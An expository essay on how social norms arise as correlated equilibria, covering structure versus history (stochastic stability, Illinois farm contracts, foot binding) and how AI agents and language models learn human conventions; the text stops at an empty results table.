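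Visible groups make a third outcome possible. LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* uses the example of Dr. Seuss's sneetches, only some of whom have stars on their bellies. If starred sneetches demand 6 from the others, and the others demand 4 from them, nothing is wasted. As with the 90–10 split, each does best to follow the rule if the others do, so the rule can be a convention in Vanderschraaf's sense. Adam and Berta could have used a coin or the day of the week to share the advantage over time. But a category that people keep for life gives the same signal at every meeting, so the same people always get the smaller share.

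The unequal rule can arise without prejudice. O'Connor's *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017) shows how group size can be enough. If one group makes up 90 per cent of the population and people meet at random, minority members deal with the other group in about nine meetings out of ten, and majority members in only one out of ten. The minority therefore learns how to deal with the majority much faster than the majority learns how to deal with the minority. Suppose the majority's demands are at first spread evenly over 4, 5 and 6. A minority member then expects 4 from demanding 4, 3.33 from demanding 5 and 2 from demanding 6, and soon learns to demand 4. By the time the majority has learned much about the minority, a majority member gets the most by demanding 6.

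The minority's disadvantage depends on what the majority demands at first. If 80 per cent of the majority demanded only 4, the faster-learning minority would find that demanding 6 gave the highest payoff, and would end up with the larger share. But O'Connor finds that risk aversion, a preference for one's own group, and existing norms that discriminate against the minority all strengthen the disadvantage.

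The economists Edward Cartwright and Myrna Wooders asked in general terms when a correlated equilibrium looks like a set of group norms. They propose four conditions:

1. Members of the same group get their recommendations on the same terms, so that people conform within groups.
2. What one group does carries no information about what another does.
3. People in the same group have similar characteristics.
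4. The behaviour of each group is predictable enough that nobody would want to change their action after seeing what everybody did.

Equilibria that meet conditions 1 to 3 exist very generally, and equilibria that meet all four exist in games with many players. Cartwright and Wooders also consider people who stereotype, meaning they expect every member of a group to behave alike. They find that stereotyping does not make the person who does it worse off, though it may or may not benefit society. Such a stereotype can persist even if nobody benefits from it, because nobody who holds it has a reason of their own to give it up.

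The sneetches' rule can still break down if enough plain sneetches defy it together. A starred sneetch who demands 6 gets it from a plain sneetch who asks for 4, but gets nothing from one who insists on 5. A demand of 5 succeeds with both. Once more than one in six plain sneetches insist on 5, starred sneetches therefore do better to demand 5 as well. Until the starred sneetches learn this, plain sneetches who insist on 5 get nothing from any who still demand 6.

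## Does structure or history decide which norm a society has?

A rule under which plain sneetches demand 6 and starred sneetches settle for 4 would be exactly as stable as the one that favours the stars. The payoffs do not explain why one group gets more, so the explanation has to come from what the sneetches did earlier. This suggests that, in general, structure (the payoffs, the signals people can observe and the pattern of who meets whom) determines which norms can last, and history (past accidents and deliberate acts) determines which of those norms a society has.

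The first half of the thesis follows from the obedience conditions, at least if the payoffs include how people feel about breaking a rule. The second half is open to dispute, because if societies with the same structure always ended up with the same norm, their different pasts would not matter.

Theorists who treat norms as correlated equilibria do not claim to explain which norm arises. Vanderschraaf's *Convention as correlated equilibrium* (1995) argues that game theory helps explain why a convention is stable, but that a full account of how it emerges needs a theory of equilibrium selection. Gintis conceded much the same about his choreographer, and Lahno concludes that the theory needs help from sociology or psychology. Acemoglu and Jackson, in *How cooperation evolves*, object that matching norms to equilibria gives little insight into why trust emerges in some societies but not others.

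### Swapping the colours

Suppose the lights at a crossing always show opposite colours to the two roads. Drivers could follow a custom of stopping on red and going on green, or the reverse. Under either custom, a driver at Lahno's crossing gains 1 by doing his part, whether that is to stop or to go, if the other driver does hers. The obedience conditions depend on the probabilities of the recommended actions and the payoffs from them, not on the colours, so swapping the colours leaves every condition unchanged. The payoffs therefore cannot explain why drivers stop on red rather than on green.

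The argument requires that the two signals be interchangeable, and real signals often are not. Lahno's lights include a phase in which both roads have red. Suppose again that it lasts 10 seconds in every minute and that each road has green for 25. If the custom were to go on red and stop on green, drivers would collide during those 10 seconds, and each would expect 1.25 on average, compared with 1.42 if they stopped on red. Structure therefore makes stopping on red the better custom, but it does not rule out going on red, which would still be self-enforcing. A driver who saw red would think there was a 5/7 chance that the other road had green and that its driver would stop, so he would expect 10/7 from going and 1 from stopping.

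### More norms to choose from

Correlated equilibrium allows more possible norms than Nash equilibrium, so it leaves more for history to decide. Without a signal, Adam and Berta have two pure equilibria, wrestling and film. If they can both see a coin, they have four possible rules, since each side can stand for either place. If they use the day of the week, they have 2⁷ = 128. All 128 rules are conventions in Vanderschraaf's sense, and Adam's average payoff ranges from 1 if they always go to the film to 2 if they always go to the wrestling. Private signals add arrangements such as Aumann's three cards, and repeating the game adds more, as the folk theorem shows.

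Gintis prefers correlated equilibrium partly because it applies so widely, but this generality weakens its predictions. A theorist who knows only the payoffs and that the couple own a calendar can say that they will probably meet, but not which of the 128 weekly plans they will follow. Structure limits the options, since people cannot use a signal they cannot see. For example, a rule based on who arrived first works only where people can see who arrives.

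### Rare mistakes over a long time

Some evolutionary models give structure a much larger role. In 1993, Peyton Young and, separately, Mailath, Kandori and Rob published papers in *Econometrica* that added a small but permanent rate of error to models in which people adapt to each other. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob found that these errors drastically reduce the set of equilibria that matter in the long run.

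Suppose two people who meet get 3 each if both follow custom A, 2 each if both follow custom B, and nothing if they differ. If a share x of the population follows A, a person expects 3x from A and 2(1 − x) from B, so A is the better choice when x is above 2/5. A society that follows B will therefore move to A if more than 40 per cent of its members try A by mistake at the same time, while more than 60 per cent would have to make the opposite mistake for a society to leave A.

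The difference becomes very large when mistakes are rare. In a group of ten, suppose everyone responds to what the whole group did in the last period, and switches if the two customs look equally good. Each person also has a 1 per cent chance per period of choosing the other custom by mistake. At least four people err together about once in 500,000 periods, which is enough to move the group from B to A, while the six mistakes needed to move it from A to B happen together only about once in 5 billion. The group will keep changing customs, but over a very long time it will spend about 10,000 times as long following A as following B, whichever it started with. Theorists call A stochastically stable because the share of time the group spends following it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer.

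The custom that wins in the long run need not be the best one. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, a review of the theory and evidence, Young (2015) points out that errors in a two-choice coordination game favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to do either thing. Suppose that hunters who hunt stag together get 3 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter gets 2 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the others do it. A society that hunts stag will therefore switch to hare if just over one-third of its members hunt hare by mistake, but switching back takes mistakes by more than two-thirds. Over a long time, this society will mostly hunt hares, and its members will get 2 each instead of 3.

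The result also depends on how people err. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a theorem by Bergin and Lipman (1996) that any stable state can be the one selected, given suitable error rates. In the group of ten, suppose that people living under A were more careless or curious and tried the other custom 10 per cent of the time, while those living under B still did so 1 per cent of the time. The group would then leave A about 70 times as often as it left B. To predict a society's norm from its structure, a theorist must therefore know why its members depart from their norms, as well as what they gain by following them.

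Errors also do not select between a norm and its relabelled version. If two customs have equal payoffs, half the population has to err to cause a switch in either direction, and the society will spend half its time in each. This is true of stopping on red and going on red when the lights always show opposite colours. It is true even with the all-red phase, which gives stopping on red a higher payoff. With Lahno's payoffs, a driver who meets followers of the two customs equally often still expects exactly 1 from either, so the threshold remains one half. Stochastic stability can explain why drivers have some rule for traffic lights, but not why the rule is to stop on red.

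### How long is the long run?

In a group of ten that makes one choice a day, the move from B to A takes about 1,400 years on average. In a group of 100, 40 people must make a mistake on the same day, and the average wait is more than 10⁵⁰ days. No society lasts that long, so a society's starting point would decide its norm for as long as anyone could observe it. *Coalitional stochastic stability* notes that Glenn Ellison raised this problem in 1993.

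Ellison also showed that change can be much faster when people respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the 100 people form a ring and each meets only the person on either side. Someone with one neighbour following A and one following B gets 3 from A and 2 from B, and so chooses A. If two adjacent people try A by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the people next to them switch too. Custom A then spreads by one person in each direction per period and covers the ring 49 periods later. Two adjacent people err together about once in 100 periods. A change from A to B would require practically everybody to err at once, because a cluster of people following B shrinks from its edges.

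The pattern of contact affects how fast a norm is selected more than which norm is selected. According to *Building Stable Conventions*, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network if people choose best replies and make all mistakes equally often. When two customs are equally good, a person on the border between them does as well with either, so the border does not tend to move in either direction. This fits the online naming experiment, where all the names were equally good and several persisted among people who met only their neighbours.

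How much history explains depends on how far apart the payoffs are, how often people experiment, and how locally they interact. An inferior custom could last for centuries in a large village where everyone watches everyone else, but could disappear within a generation among scattered households that copy their neighbours.

### An event that everyone remembers

People in these models react to the recent past and do not think about the future. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, study people who do. Each person chooses once whether to cooperate, and keeps to that choice with an older partner and then with a younger one. Two people who cooperate gain β each. A person who cooperates alone loses α, and a person who refuses gets 0. She therefore cooperates if

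(1 − λ) × a + λ × b ≥ α/(α + β),

where a is the probability that the older partner cooperated, b is the probability that the younger one will cooperate if she does, and λ is the weight she gives to the younger partner. The right-hand side is the confidence that cooperation requires. She sees only an unclear sign of what the older partner did. But a few people are prominent, and everyone in later generations knows what they did.

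To see when the past matters, suppose people care equally about their older and younger partners, 5 per cent of people always cooperate and 5 per cent always refuse, and the most telling sign is three times as likely after one action as after the other. If the last prominent person cooperated and everyone free to choose has followed, a person starts out 95 per cent sure that her older partner cooperated. The worst possible sign lowers this to 86 per cent. She is also 95 per cent sure that her younger partner will cooperate, so her average confidence is at least about 91 per cent. If the last prominent person refused and everyone free to choose has followed, the best possible sign raises her confidence in her older partner from 5 to only 14 per cent. Even if she could be 95 per cent sure of her younger partner, her average confidence would be only 54 per cent. The following table gives the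 results for the equilibrium with the most cooperation.

| Confidence required | After a prominent person cooperated | After a prominent person refused |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.475 | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| 0.475 to 0.54 | Cooperation | Refusal at first, then cooperation by some |
| 0.54 to 0.91 | Cooperation | Refusal |
| Above 0.91 | Cooperation that fades, or none | Refusal |

If cooperating alone costs 2 and cooperating together gains 1, the required confidence that a partner will cooperate is 2/3. Two societies with these payoffs and the same kinds of signs will have opposite norms if their last prominent members acted differently. Each norm lasts until another prominent person breaks it. In the bottom row, cooperation can start after a good example but wears off. The first successor knows that her older partner cooperated, the second is a little less sure, and the doubt grows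 with each successor after that.

The remembered act in this model is a public signal. Acemoglu and Jackson note that any other shared belief about the past could play the same part. The past selects a norm as a coin or a calendar does, by giving everyone the same reason to expect the same behaviour. The payoffs determine whether people have reason to act on that signal, since in the top row the past makes no difference.

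Prominent people can also change a norm on purpose. Suppose the required confidence is 0.52 and people have been refusing to cooperate. An ordinary person who cooperated would leave an unclear sign, which the next person would probably misread. A prominent person knows that everyone will see her cooperate and will expect others to follow. She can be 95 per cent sure that her younger partner will cooperate, so she needs only a 9 per cent chance that the older one did, and a fairly encouraging sign is enough to give her that. If the required confidence is 2/3, she needs a 38 per cent chance, but even the best sign gives her 14 per cent. In that case, only somebody who cooperates regardless of her own payoff can end the distrust.

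Acemoglu and Jackson illustrate this with Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of the Springboks, a team long associated with apartheid, when he presented them with the 1995 Rugby World Cup trophy. Another example is George Washington, whose refusal of a third term set a limit that later presidents observed. These examples fit the model but do not test it, because nobody measured expectations before and after. Acemoglu and Jackson also focus on the most cooperative equilibrium, but for some payoffs a society with the same past could follow a less cooperative one, so the model does not fully solve the selection problem.

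### Bargaining with the same rules

A direct test is to give several groups the same game and see whether they reach the same norm. Young describes an experiment by Gallo (2014) in which groups of six buyers repeatedly divided 17 tokens with a computerised seller. A buyer and the seller each demanded a number of tokens, and both got what they demanded if the total was 17 or less. Gallo chose 17 so that nobody could propose exactly a half or a third. Before each choice, a buyer saw some of the demands the seller had recently made of the buyers that buyer was connected to. The seller nearly always chose a best reply to a sample of the buyers' earlier demands.

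Gallo counted a norm as established when at least five of the six buyers asked for the same amount for four rounds in a row. This happened in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average, and the buyers' share ranged from 9 to 14 tokens. No theory based only on the rules of the game could have predicted which share a group would settle on.

But structure did affect the outcomes. Buyers demanded about 10 per cent more when each had four neighbours than when five of them were connected only to a sixth. Stochastic stability predicts this difference. A buyer with one neighbour sees two past demands, so a single aggressive one is half of his evidence and may lead him to ask for less. A buyer with four neighbours sees eight, so one aggressive demand is less likely to make him ask for less. The network accounts for a difference of about one token, while demands varied by five tokens between groups.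 The rest of that variation came from who was in each group and what happened to them in the early rounds. But 50 rounds are too few to show the very long run, when structure should matter most.

### Farm contracts in Illinois

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence in Young's review comes from farming. Illinois landowners and tenants often agree to split each harvest in fixed proportions. Young and Burke (2001) examined a survey of several thousand farms and found that more than 98 per cent of these contracts gave the landowner a half, two-fifths or a third, though one would expect many different splits because land, skill and other job opportunities vary. The landowner's customary share was a half in the north and a third or two-fifths in the south. In Tazewell County, in the north, almost everybody used a half, though the best farms were nearly twice as productive as the worst. Farms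 with the same quality of soil often had different contracts in different regions.

In Young and Burke's model, a landowner weighs the rent from a contract against the benefit of using the same contract as the neighbours, and the tenant must earn at least as much as in other work. Contracts come up for renewal one at a time, and landowners usually choose the best option but sometimes do not. The long-run probability of any pattern of contracts is then proportional to

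e^(b × (R + g × C)),

where R is the total rent, C is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same contract, g is the benefit of matching a neighbour, and b is higher the more reliably people choose the best option.

Suppose tenants can earn 50 elsewhere, and most farms in a region yield 80. A tenant who kept half would get 40 and one who kept three-fifths would get 48, so landowners have to offer two-thirds. On a farm in the same region that yields 110, the tenant would accept half, or 55, and the landowner would gain about 18 by offering half instead of two-thirds. But if all four neighbouring farms use the two-thirds contract, the landowner will still offer it as long as matching each neighbour is worth more than about 4.6. In a richer region, an identical farm would split the harvest equally.

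This case supports the structural explanation more than it first seems to. The boundary between the customs roughly follows the southern limit of the last major glaciation, and the land to the north is generally flatter and more productive. The model implies that regional customs will follow average soil quality in the long run. Local custom explains why neighboring farms use the same contract and why tenants on good land in the south earn so much. Historical accident would matter most in explaining the preference for a few simple fractions and least in explaining the north–south difference.

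The evidence for custom is indirect, because Young and Burke lacked the data to estimate g. Some unobserved feature of each region might explain the uniformity. Young replies that such a feature would be unlikely to produce shares of exactly a half, two-fifths or a third. Tenants on better land earn more without being noticeably more productive, which also suggests that custom keeps landowners from claiming the extra value.

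### Persistence and sudden change

Some norms have outlasted the circumstances that produced them. Germany's pension system, which dates from the 1880s, first set the retirement age at 70 and later lowered it to 65, and other countries copied parts of it. In the early 1960s, American law began letting people retire at any age from 62 to 65 with roughly the same expected benefits. Yet Americans' retirements still clustered at 65 until well into the 1990s. Young takes this as evidence that people had come to see 65 as the "normal" age. However, Medicare, the public health insurance that starts at 65, gave many Americans a separate reason to wait.

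Structure also affects how much diversity a society will have. Della Lena and Dindo (2019), in *On the Evolution of Norms in Strategic Environments*, model two communities in which parents and peers influence children's norms. If adults face many different games in which they do better by matching, as in choosing a language, the communities end up with the same norm. If they face many games in which they do better by doing the opposite, as in fights over territory, their norms may diverge or lose their influence. But if people always play the same game, the result can depend on the norms they started with. The theory still needs testing, but it suggests that structure better explains whether a society will be uniform than which norm its members will share.

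Foot binding is Young's main example of sudden change. From childhood, Chinese girls had their feet wrapped so tightly that their feet stayed three to four inches long. The custom began under the Sung dynasty (960–1279) and was common by the Ming (1368–1644). Families feared that daughters with natural feet would not find good husbands, and imperial bans failed. The custom then disappeared almost entirely within a generation. Gerry Mackie (1996) attributes this to reformers who organised "natural foot societies", whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Member families could provide husbands for each other's daughters, whereas a family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's prospects.

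If Mackie is right, the payoffs explain why footbinding was so hard to leave and why it could collapse so quickly, but not why it ended when it did, because that depended on reformers appearing and gathering enough families. His evidence is a historical narrative, so it cannot show how much of the decline was due to changes in the economy or in attitudes that made binding less worthwhile anyway.

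Structure and history can be hard to separate, as the case of duelling shows. Swords gave way to pistols in the eighteenth century, and duels became deadlier. In France, duellists later returned to the rapier and adopted rules that limited serious injury, while the English and Americans kept their pistols. Young reports a model by Jindani (2014) that explains the different course of duelling in France and England partly by the lower death rate in France, which made the custom easier to sustain, and partly by French attitudes to honour. But the death rate was lower because of the weapons and rules that French duellists had chosen, so the payoffs that kept the custom alive in France were partly a product of its history.

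## Can an AI infer a society's norms from incentives alone?

An AI system given Adam and Berta's payoffs, but no record of where they go, cannot determine which of the 128 weekly plans they follow. It can infer that if Adam breaks the plan, Berta will resent it because she will spend the evening alone.

If the system then sees Adam set off for the wrestling one Monday, 64 plans remain. It can also infer that Berta is going there, because his choice makes sense only if she makes the same one. The incentives narrow down the possible plans, and one observation for each day of the week is enough to identify the one they both follow. A system that copied what it saw without knowing the payoffs would learn what Adam does but nothing about Berta.

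In the property game, the payoffs explain why the first to arrive fights a newcomer who refuses to yield. They don't determine whether the order of arrival matters, which side it favours, whom the custom covers or how people punish violations. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes "metanorms", informal rules about how to enforce other norms, which vary so much between societies that people new to one probably have to learn them.

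### Agents that practise with themselves

AI researchers met this problem when they trained agents to cooperate. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and in self-play it practises with copies of itself. Self-play works well for chess and Go because, in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy is equally safe against any opponent. It therefore doesn't matter which one the agent finds, but it does matter in games where the players have to coordinate.

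Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten simulated drivers on a grid. Each driver gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Drivers did well in their own group but worse in a group that drove on the other side.

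The remedy was to let the newcomer keep practising in simulation, but also to reward it for choosing the actions that members of its future group had taken in a few recorded situations. Twenty recorded actions, two from each driver, were enough to lead it to the right convention. An agent that only copied those 20 actions drove badly, because they were far too few to learn driving from. The newcomer learned to avoid collisions through practice, so it needed the recordings only to learn which side of the road to use. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up, explains that the data enlarge the convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play reaches that convention.

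In a second experiment, on language, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send a listener one of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 equally good ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and a speaker and listener who had trained separately could not understand each other. Copying was enough for a speaker, who only had to match three goals to three symbols, but not for a listener, who also had to learn to move to the landmark.

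The third experiment used a stag hunt in which each hunter received a reward of 5 for catching the stag together and 1 for a plant. Agents that practised together from scratch never learned to hunt, because early in training a hunter's partner is too clumsy to help. Agents often did learn when given a moderate number of recordings from successful hunters. Observation led them to a better equilibrium that they would not have found from the rewards alone, rather than only helping them choose between equally good customs.

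The method relies on the group already being in an equilibrium, and Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it only with artificial partners, in games where nobody had a reason to cheat.

### Strangers with no shared history

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way for agents to coordinate with strangers they have never observed. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, each wins 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers, but which one depends on chance during training, so two agents trained separately match about one time in nine. Strangers do best to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, as the number 1 did in Schelling's experiment.

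Their method, Other-Play, finds this answer by randomly relabelling the levers for the agent's partner in each round of training. The partner otherwise follows the same strategy as the agent, so a strategy that depends on a particular label earns little, while "choose the odd one out" always works.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about colour and number. Hu and colleagues reshuffled the colour labels, since swapping colours leaves the game unchanged.

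| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so nobody could tell from an agent's performance in training whether it would cooperate with strangers. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint that meant "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each agent, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The sample was small, but the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and lower in three.

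Other-Play requires its designers to specify which labels are interchangeable. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play can also leave several incompatible strategies tied for best, with no consistent way to choose between them. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the resulting method is optimal, but concluded that such a rule defeats the purpose, which was to avoid arbitrary choices.

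A more basic limitation is that Other-Play avoids conventions that relabelling would break, and many human conventions are of this kind. On a road where nothing distinguishes left from right, it can do no better than pick a side at random. A society has already chosen a side, and a newcomer has to find out which. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) studies agents that learn norms in order to work with people. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can pick up a community's rules from how its members enforce them. Its 48 rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as a requirement to write more than 400 words, so that a model cannot know them beforehand.

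### Reading rules from conduct

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer a whole set of rules by watching others. The agents live in a simulated landscape and eat apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each has a territory and one of three visible roles, such as farmer or cleaner. A learner proceeds as follows:

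1. It starts with a list of 68 candidate rules and gives each a low probability. Some are prohibitions, such as not entering another agent's territory to take apples. Others are obligations, such as the cleaners' duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.
2. For each candidate rule, it works out how much each possible action would be worth to the agent it is watching if the rule were in force. Breaking the rule carries a cost, so actions that break it are worth less.
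3. It assumes that the agent takes an action worth Q with a probability proportional to e^Q.
4. When it sees what the agent does, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of every rule that made this action more likely, and to lower the probability of the others.
5. It obeys the rules whose probability has passed a threshold, such as 95 per cent. In some experiments it instead draws rules at random according to their probabilities and obeys those for a few steps.

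Suppose the learner gives the rule "do not take apples from another's territory" a probability of 5 per cent, and sees an agent come to an apple in someone else's territory. Taking it is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0. Without the rule, the agent would walk past with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. If breaking the rule carries a penalty of 3, taking the apple is worth −2, and the agent would walk past with probability 0.88. Each time an agent walks past, the odds in favour of the rule rise by a factor of 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3. Five such observations raise the probability from 5 to 95 per cent. A single theft would then reduce it to 76 per cent.

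The learner infers a norm from seeing people pass up something they want, so it needs to know their incentives to interpret their behaviour. An agent that disliked apples would walk past them whether or not there was a rule against taking any, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the rule from watching it.

In the main experiment, one learner watched three agents that followed five rules. The table shows how many of those rules the learner had accepted, and how many of its accepted rules were real.

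| Steps observed | Share of the real rules accepted | Share of accepted rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

Three hundred steps are very few, since methods that learn from punishment without a model of rules need millions. But by the end, the others did not follow two out of three of the rules the learner had accepted. For example, it concluded that agents may not move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. It also judged each rule separately, so evidence for one rule counted towards others that overlapped with it. It often missed a real rule, that farmers must pay their cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so it looked to the learner as if there were no rule.

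Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced agents one at a time with novices. A prohibition survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600, partly because a novice cleaner could learn its duties from only one other cleaner.

They describe an agent's prior over norms as a correlating device for its beliefs about how others will behave. Each agent assumes that everyone follows the same rules, much as Hédoin's people assume that others reason as they do, so the agents come to hold similar expectations without starting from a common prior. The programmers also gave each agent a reason to comply by building in a penalty for breaking any rule it believed in, which works like Gintis's normative predisposition. When three agents began with no rules, they converged on a shared set, but many of these rules served no purpose. The built-in penalty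 probably helped keep the useless rules in place.

### Learning from punishment

People also learn rules from seeing others punished. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agents trained their classifiers on a public record of every opportunity one agent had to punish another. An agent got a small reward for punishing when its classifier predicted punishment and a penalty for punishing when it did not. The designers therefore gave agents a motive to punish with the group but did not specify what the group would punish.

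In one game, 16 agents replant berry bushes in red, green or blue. Berries of each colour grow faster when there are more of them, so everybody gains if all plant the same colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time away from eating, so each agent would also rather leave it to the others.

Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers concentrated more on one colour and earned more on average than groups without them, even after subtracting their losses from being punished. Agents with classifiers did not punish more often, so the gain came from a change in whom they punished. Some groups settled on blue, although no agent preferred it to red or green and an observer who knew everyone's tastes would have predicted one of those two. Early in training, a few agents had by chance planted blue and others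 had by chance punished those who did not, and the classifiers turned this pattern into a rule.

The agents did worse when they learned only from punishments they had seen themselves. They also did worse in the long run if their classifiers never stopped learning, and Vinitsky and colleagues are not sure why. One possibility is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, so the network forgets that it was forbidden. A norm that everyone obeys is the hardest to learn from punishment, although it shows in people's behaviour whenever they have to give something up to obey it.

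### Rules without a purpose

An AI that knew only the incentives would be most likely to miss rules that serve no practical purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it does not, although a silly rule may mean a great deal to those who follow it. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, keep the arrows warm, and use only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI that tried to work out what makes a good arrow would drop most of these practices, yet the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village.

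Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people judge whether their group enforces its important ones. In their simulation, each group has 100 members. When an important rule applies, a member who depends on it gains 1 if the bystander is someone who punishes violations and loses 1 if not. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, but they learn about it from every interaction, including those in which only a silly rule is at stake.

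Suppose 60 per cent of members are punishers but a shock has left the group unsure of this. In the simulation, a single meeting with a non-punisher lowers a member's estimate from 60 to 40 per cent. She then expects to lose 0.2 the next time she depends on an important rule, so she may well leave. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, she can observe many more bystanders before she risks anything. With that many silly rules, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 periods, with 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, the surviving groups lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share of punishers was only 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members.

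These benefits depend on silly rules lowering payoffs only slightly. Punishers lose a little in every interaction by showing that they will punish. If they lose 0.02 each time and nine rules in ten are silly, they lose 0.2 for each important interaction, which is as much as the person who depends on the rule can expect to gain from it. In that case, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. Silly rules also lowered payoffs without any benefit when members already knew how many punishers there were.

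Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a different benefit. Their agents gathered 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took 100 steps to work and then cut the value of every later berry from 4 to 1, so agents struggled to discover the cause. A taboo on the poisonous berry helped, because anyone who ate it changed colour and other agents could gain reward by punishing them. An agent that punished an offender gained a net 15 and the offender lost 35, while an agent that punished anyone else lost 20. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry gave agents more practice, so they learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably.

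The benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) that pointless rules can improve a group's ability to enforce useful ones. In the 2020 version, however, the program marked the offenders, so the agents never had to work out the rules. The agents punished offenders because the program rewarded them for it, although each punishment lowered the group's total reward by 20.

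Incentives can still help an AI sort the rules it observes into important and silly ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that important rules vary between places only for a reason, whereas silly rules can vary for any reason or none. A system that has moved to another country should therefore expect familiar rules about speeding but not about dress. If it cannot obey every rule in an emergency, it should give up the silly ones first. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems interpret rules by reasoning about what the people affected would agree to. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer matter once the emergency is over. This works for rules with a purpose, but an outsider could not use it to work out a silly rule such as the one about dark feathers.

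Silly rules may matter to people even when an AI can identify them as silly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether, if many artificial agents (self-driving cars on a motorway, for example) ignored silly rules, people would find it harder to tell whether the important rules still hold. They did not include such agents in their simulation.

### Norms that a designer computes

A designer who controls all the agents can choose a norm instead of inferring one. For a single meeting, she can compute the best correlated equilibrium, such as the device that gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25 in Aumann's game of chicken, and program the agents to follow it.

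If some drivers may malfunction, the designer should also require a margin of safety. If a is the probability that the device tells both drivers to hold back, and b the probability that it sends only driver 2 ahead, then driver 1, when told to hold back, gains (2b − a)/(a + b) on average by obeying. If the designer requires this gain to be at least 0.5 for both drivers, a cannot exceed b or the probability of sending only driver 1 ahead. The best device then gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3, as Aumann's three cards do. The margin lowers each driver's expected payoff by 0.25.

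The computation assumes that all the agents receive signals from the same device. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from several firms that meet in new traffic situations every day. Two firms could solve the same program and obtain the same probabilities, but they would still have to agree on which events serve as signals and what each one means. On existing roads, human drivers have already settled much of this, and the firms have to learn it from them.

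## How well do language models know and follow human norms?

People have also written about their customs in highway codes, etiquette columns, novels and complaints. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, so it learns from a record of what many societies have done. That record contains much of the history that explains why a society follows one norm when incentives alone would support several.

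### What Americans consider appropriate

For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked each language model five times per scenario to estimate the average American rating, and compared how far each model and each person was from the true average.

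GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the averages, GPT-5's for 91 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's for 82 per cent. People could give only whole numbers, so the first two columns below use rounded estimates for the models too.

| Model | Average error | People it beat | Error on "mumble at the movies" | Error on "kiss at the movies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
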